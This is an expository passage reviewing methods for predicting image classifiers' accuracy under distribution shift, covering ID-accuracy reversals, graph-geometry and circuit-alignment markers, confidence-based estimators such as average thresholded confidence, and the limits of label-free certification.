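A large study by Wenzel and colleagues, as summarised by Teney and colleagues, found some cases where OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy and others like this one. On some datasets, models with nearly equal ID accuracy had very different OOD accuracies. On others, the shift was so severe that every model did badly, whatever its ID accuracy.

### When ID accuracy ranks models backwards

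Suppose a bird's shape indicates its class correctly in 90% of both ID and OOD photographs, while the background does so in 95% of ID photographs but only 10% of OOD ones. A network that uses the background will then have higher ID accuracy than one that uses shape, but far lower OOD accuracy.

Wenzel and colleagues did not find such a reversal, but Teney and colleagues found it on five of the six datasets they tested. One was Waterbirds, an artificial dataset in which the usual pairing of birds and backgrounds switches between training and test images. Another was a collection of research abstracts, which a small language model sorted into 172 categories after training on abstracts from a different period.

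Their most detailed experiment used Camelyon17. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seed, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer for one to ten passes through the data. Within a single network, accuracy at the new hospital (OOD accuracy) tended to fall as ID accuracy rose, although ID accuracy varied little. They then trained thousands of other last layers with a penalty that pushes them to use different features. ID accuracy varied much more across these layers, and as it increased, OOD accuracy first rose and then fell.

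When Teney and colleagues pooled the ten networks and kept only the last layers trained for ten passes, the falling pattern disappeared. They argue that earlier studies missed such patterns because they tested too narrow a selection of models. Their evidence that reversals occur on real data is convincing, but it is less informative about how often users will meet one, because the penalty is designed to produce unusual classifiers. Much of the effect appears between stages of the same training run, so it matters most to someone deciding when to stop training.

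Measuring the shift could help users decide whether to trust ID accuracy. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) studies vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. On POPE, a test that asks whether an object is present, error on the source data determined the models' ranking until the estimated shift exceeded about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Above that, the ranking depended on a measure of how much each model relies on particular cues. The method needs a good estimate of the shift, since adding 0.1 to every part of the estimate doubled the average loss from picking the wrong model.

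### Graphs of the training features

Hazratian and Zia (2025), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, tried to predict accuracy under changed conditions from ID features alone. For each class, they build a graph in which two images are linked if each is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours. They then compute two numbers and average each over the classes:

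- Torsion is the sum of the logarithms of the non-zero eigenvalues of the graph's normalized Laplacian, a matrix that describes its links. It tends to be larger when there are more ways to connect all the images.
- Curvature compares the neighbourhoods of two linked images, $u$ and $v$:

$$\kappa(u,v) = 1-\frac{W_1(\mu_u,\mu_v)}{d(u,v)}$$

Here $d(u,v)$ is the distance between the images in the graph, and $W_1$ is the average distance needed to move one image's neighbours onto the other's. If the images are 1 apart and their neighbours need to move only 0.6 on average, the curvature is 0.4.

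Hazratian and Zia saved a ResNet-18 at many stages of its training on CIFAR-10 and tested each checkpoint on newly collected and corrupted images of the same classes. The rank correlation with OOD accuracy was −0.88 for torsion and 0.68 for curvature. Two simpler measures correlated more strongly, with −0.91 for the length of the feature vectors and 0.93 for anisotropy, which measures how unevenly the features spread over directions. The comparison does not include ID accuracy.

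All these correlations may largely reflect training time. Accuracy improves as a network trains, so any quantity that changes steadily during training will correlate with it. Choosing the checkpoint with the best torsion gave 89.75% accuracy, the highest available, but that checkpoint was from epoch 199, apparently the last, so keeping the final network would have done equally well. Choosing by a score that combines torsion and curvature gave 86.25%, at epoch 160, and choosing by curvature alone gave 71.25%, at epoch 60.

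The published p-values also suggest the measures were not all compared on the same checkpoints. A correlation of 0.68 and its stated p-value imply about 20 checkpoints, while the figures for another measure imply about 130. Hazratian and Zia intend the combined score only for ranking checkpoints within one run, so it isn't meant for choosing between separately trained models. They call the method label-free because it needs no OOD labels, but building a graph for each class requires ID labels.

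### Comparing circuits across training domains

In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) study circuits, the connections inside a network that contribute most to a particular output. Their method requires training data from several domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons. It extracts a circuit for each class in each domain and compares the circuits between domains. The circuit alignment score is the average similarity of circuits for the same class minus the average similarity of circuits for different classes.

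One study tested 48 networks on PACS, which has seven classes shown in four domains (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches). The networks were trained on three of the domains, and the fourth supplied the OOD images. The score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with OOD accuracy, compared with 0.73 for ID accuracy. On two larger datasets, the score's correlations were 0.82 and 0.79, compared with 0.68 and 0.62 for ID accuracy.

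This is the strongest result for a marker computed without images from the new setting, but it depends on having several domains. With only one domain, the correlation fell to between 0.39 and 0.52. A user with several labelled domains could also leave one out of training and measure accuracy on it, but the comparison doesn't include this obvious alternative. Banerjee and colleagues also prove that the ranking by circuit alignment approaches the true ranking as the number of domains grows. However, the proof assumes the main thing a user would want to know, which is whether more accurate networks have higher scores.

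### Comparing confidence in two settings

A user with unlabelled images from the new setting can compare the network's average confidence on them, $c_T$, with its average confidence on ID images, $c_S$. The network's ID accuracy, $a_S$, is also known, so the only unknown is its accuracy in the new setting, $a_T$.

The difference of confidences, which Guillory and colleagues proposed in 2021, can be turned into an estimate by assuming that overconfidence, the gap between average confidence and accuracy, is the same in both settings. Replacing the unknown $c_T - a_T$ with $c_S - a_S$ gives

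$$\hat a_T = c_T-(c_S-a_S) = a_S-(c_S-c_T)$$

Suppose a network has an ID accuracy of 92%, an average ID confidence of 95% and an average confidence of 88% in the new setting. Confidence has fallen by 7 points, so the predicted accuracy is 92 − 7 = 85%. The network was overconfident by 3 points on ID images, and the prediction is correct only if that gap is the same in the new setting. If the gap has grown to 13 points, the true accuracy is 88 − 13 = 75%.

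Average thresholded confidence (Garg et al., 2022) uses a threshold instead of averages. The user chooses a threshold $t$ so that the share of ID images with confidence below $t$ equals the ID error rate. The predicted accuracy in the new setting is the share of images with confidence at or above $t$. For example, if ID accuracy is 92%, then 8% of ID images must fall below $t$. If 19% of the new images fall below $t$, the predicted accuracy is 81%.

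The threshold doesn't have to separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. On ID images, the number of wrong answers above it equals the number of correct answers below it, so the two kinds of mistake cancel. In the new setting, the error of the estimate is

$$\hat a_T-a_T = P(\text{wrong},\, s\ge t)-P(\text{correct},\, s<t)$$

where $s$ is the confidence. The estimate is too high when confident mistakes become more common than hesitant correct answers.

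### Unlabelled images do not always help

In Banerjee and colleagues' comparison on PACS, the rank correlation with OOD accuracy was 0.63 for the difference of confidences, 0.58 for average thresholded confidence, and 0.73 for ID accuracy. ID accuracy had the highest correlation of the three, even though only the other two used images from the new setting. The three measures ranked in the same order on the two larger datasets.

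Peng and colleagues' results are more mixed. For each training domain, they trained up to 144 vision transformers and tested them on domains with the same classes. Besides PACS and Camelyon17, they used Terra Incognita, which contains photographs of wild animals from cameras at different locations. The table averages the rank correlations that the supplement reports for each of the 26 pairs of domains. The energy-based measure is MDE, which summarises how energy varies over the new images.

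| Measure | PACS | Camelyon17 | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Average confidence on new images | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Energy-based measure (MDE) | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Dependency depth bias | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

Confidence on the new images predicted accuracy better than ID accuracy did for new hospitals, but worse for new camera locations. The hospital figures, from Camelyon17, average only two pairs. The supplement also reports RankMe, the measure of how widely features spread. The sign of its correlation with accuracy depended on the target. On PACS, the correlation was positive for every pair except the three in which the new images were sketches.

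The last row is Peng and colleagues' own measure. According to Papernotes' summary of *Inside-Out*, it weights each connection by how much the network's output changes when that connection is removed. It then divides the total weight on deep layers by the total on shallow layers and takes the logarithm. If the deep total is 9 and the shallow total is 1, the natural logarithm gives 2.2. The idea is that deep layers represent more abstract features, which should survive a change of style or camera better than local details.

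Peng and colleagues present this measure for use before deployment, but it doesn't appear to be an ID-only marker. Their abstract describes choosing a model for unlabelled target data. In the supplement's plots, the same networks trained on paintings have one range of values for photographs and another for sketches, which couldn't happen if the measure used only paintings.

The circuit-based marker did better than ID accuracy on 23 of the 26 pairs, though its advantage on PACS is small. Any measure can also get a high correlation on PACS by separating two groups of networks: those from two of the six starting points, which averaged below 25% accuracy on new domains, and those from the other four, which averaged between 66% and 70%. Peng and colleagues recommend the dividing line between deep and shallow layers that correlated best with OOD performance, so labels from the new settings influenced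 the design. Finding a circuit takes about 13 times as long as an ordinary pass through the network.

The paper also proposes a measure for monitoring a single deployed network, based on how much its circuit on new images differs from its circuit on ID images. In the proceedings abstract of *Inside-Out*, the average improvement over existing measures is 13.4% for choosing models and 34.1% for monitoring. The abstract on the conference website gives 11.0% and 45.3%.

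### Confident mistakes

The bird example shows how badly a confidence estimate can fail. Suppose the network uses only the background and has a confidence of 95% on every photograph. On ID images this is perfectly calibrated, because the background gives the right answer 95% of the time. In the new setting the backgrounds are just as clear, so confidence stays at 95% while accuracy falls to 10%. The difference of confidences is zero, so the predicted accuracy is still 95%. Average thresholded confidence fails too, because the distribution of confidences hasn't changed.

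Measuring how often several networks agree doesn't solve this problem if they all rely on the background. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that agreement can even increase while predictions are consistently wrong. To address this, it adds the predictions of a foundation model, a large network trained on very diverse data. This should help when the foundation model makes different mistakes from the other networks, but it would still miss mistakes they all share.

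### What can be certified without labels

At best, a marker computed from ID data can help rank models. It can't guarantee a level of accuracy, because a model has one marker value but a different accuracy in each new setting. Hazratian and Zia's ResNet-18 was 95.3% accurate on CIFAR-10, 88.5% and 82.2% on two newer sets of photographs of the same classes, and 76.4% on the most severely corrupted images.

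Unlabelled images from the new setting can help estimate accuracy there if two conditions hold. An image's correct label must be the same in both settings, and every kind of image in the new setting must also occur in the labelled data. Suppose a network is 95% accurate on bright images and 70% accurate on dark ones, and 20% of ID images are dark. Its ID accuracy is 90%. If half the images in the new setting are dark, its accuracy there is 82.5%, provided that the bright and dark images are otherwise the same as in the ID data.

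*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) proves a more general version of this result that covers cases where some source labels are also missing, and derives an estimator whose uncertainty can be calculated. But if a new scanner produces images unlike any in the labelled data, there are no similar labelled images to reweight. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a theoretical framework that handles such cases by letting the learner abstain when it can't certify that its performance will carry over.

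No method can check from unlabelled images alone whether the labels have kept their meaning. Two hospitals might send identical images but disagree on whether a borderline growth counts as a tumour. Any estimate made without labels would be the same for both hospitals, but the network's accuracy would differ.

A random sample of labelled images from the new setting removes the need for these assumptions. If a network gets 85% of 200 such images right, the 95% confidence interval is about 5 points either side. In Banerjee and colleagues' tests on PACS, average thresholded confidence, which estimates accuracy from unlabelled data, was wrong by 5.3 points on average. Fewer than 60 randomly chosen labelled images would give an average error that small, whatever the true accuracy. The same labels can be used to test every candidate model, but the results apply only to the setting the images came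 from, so a new scanner requires a new sample.
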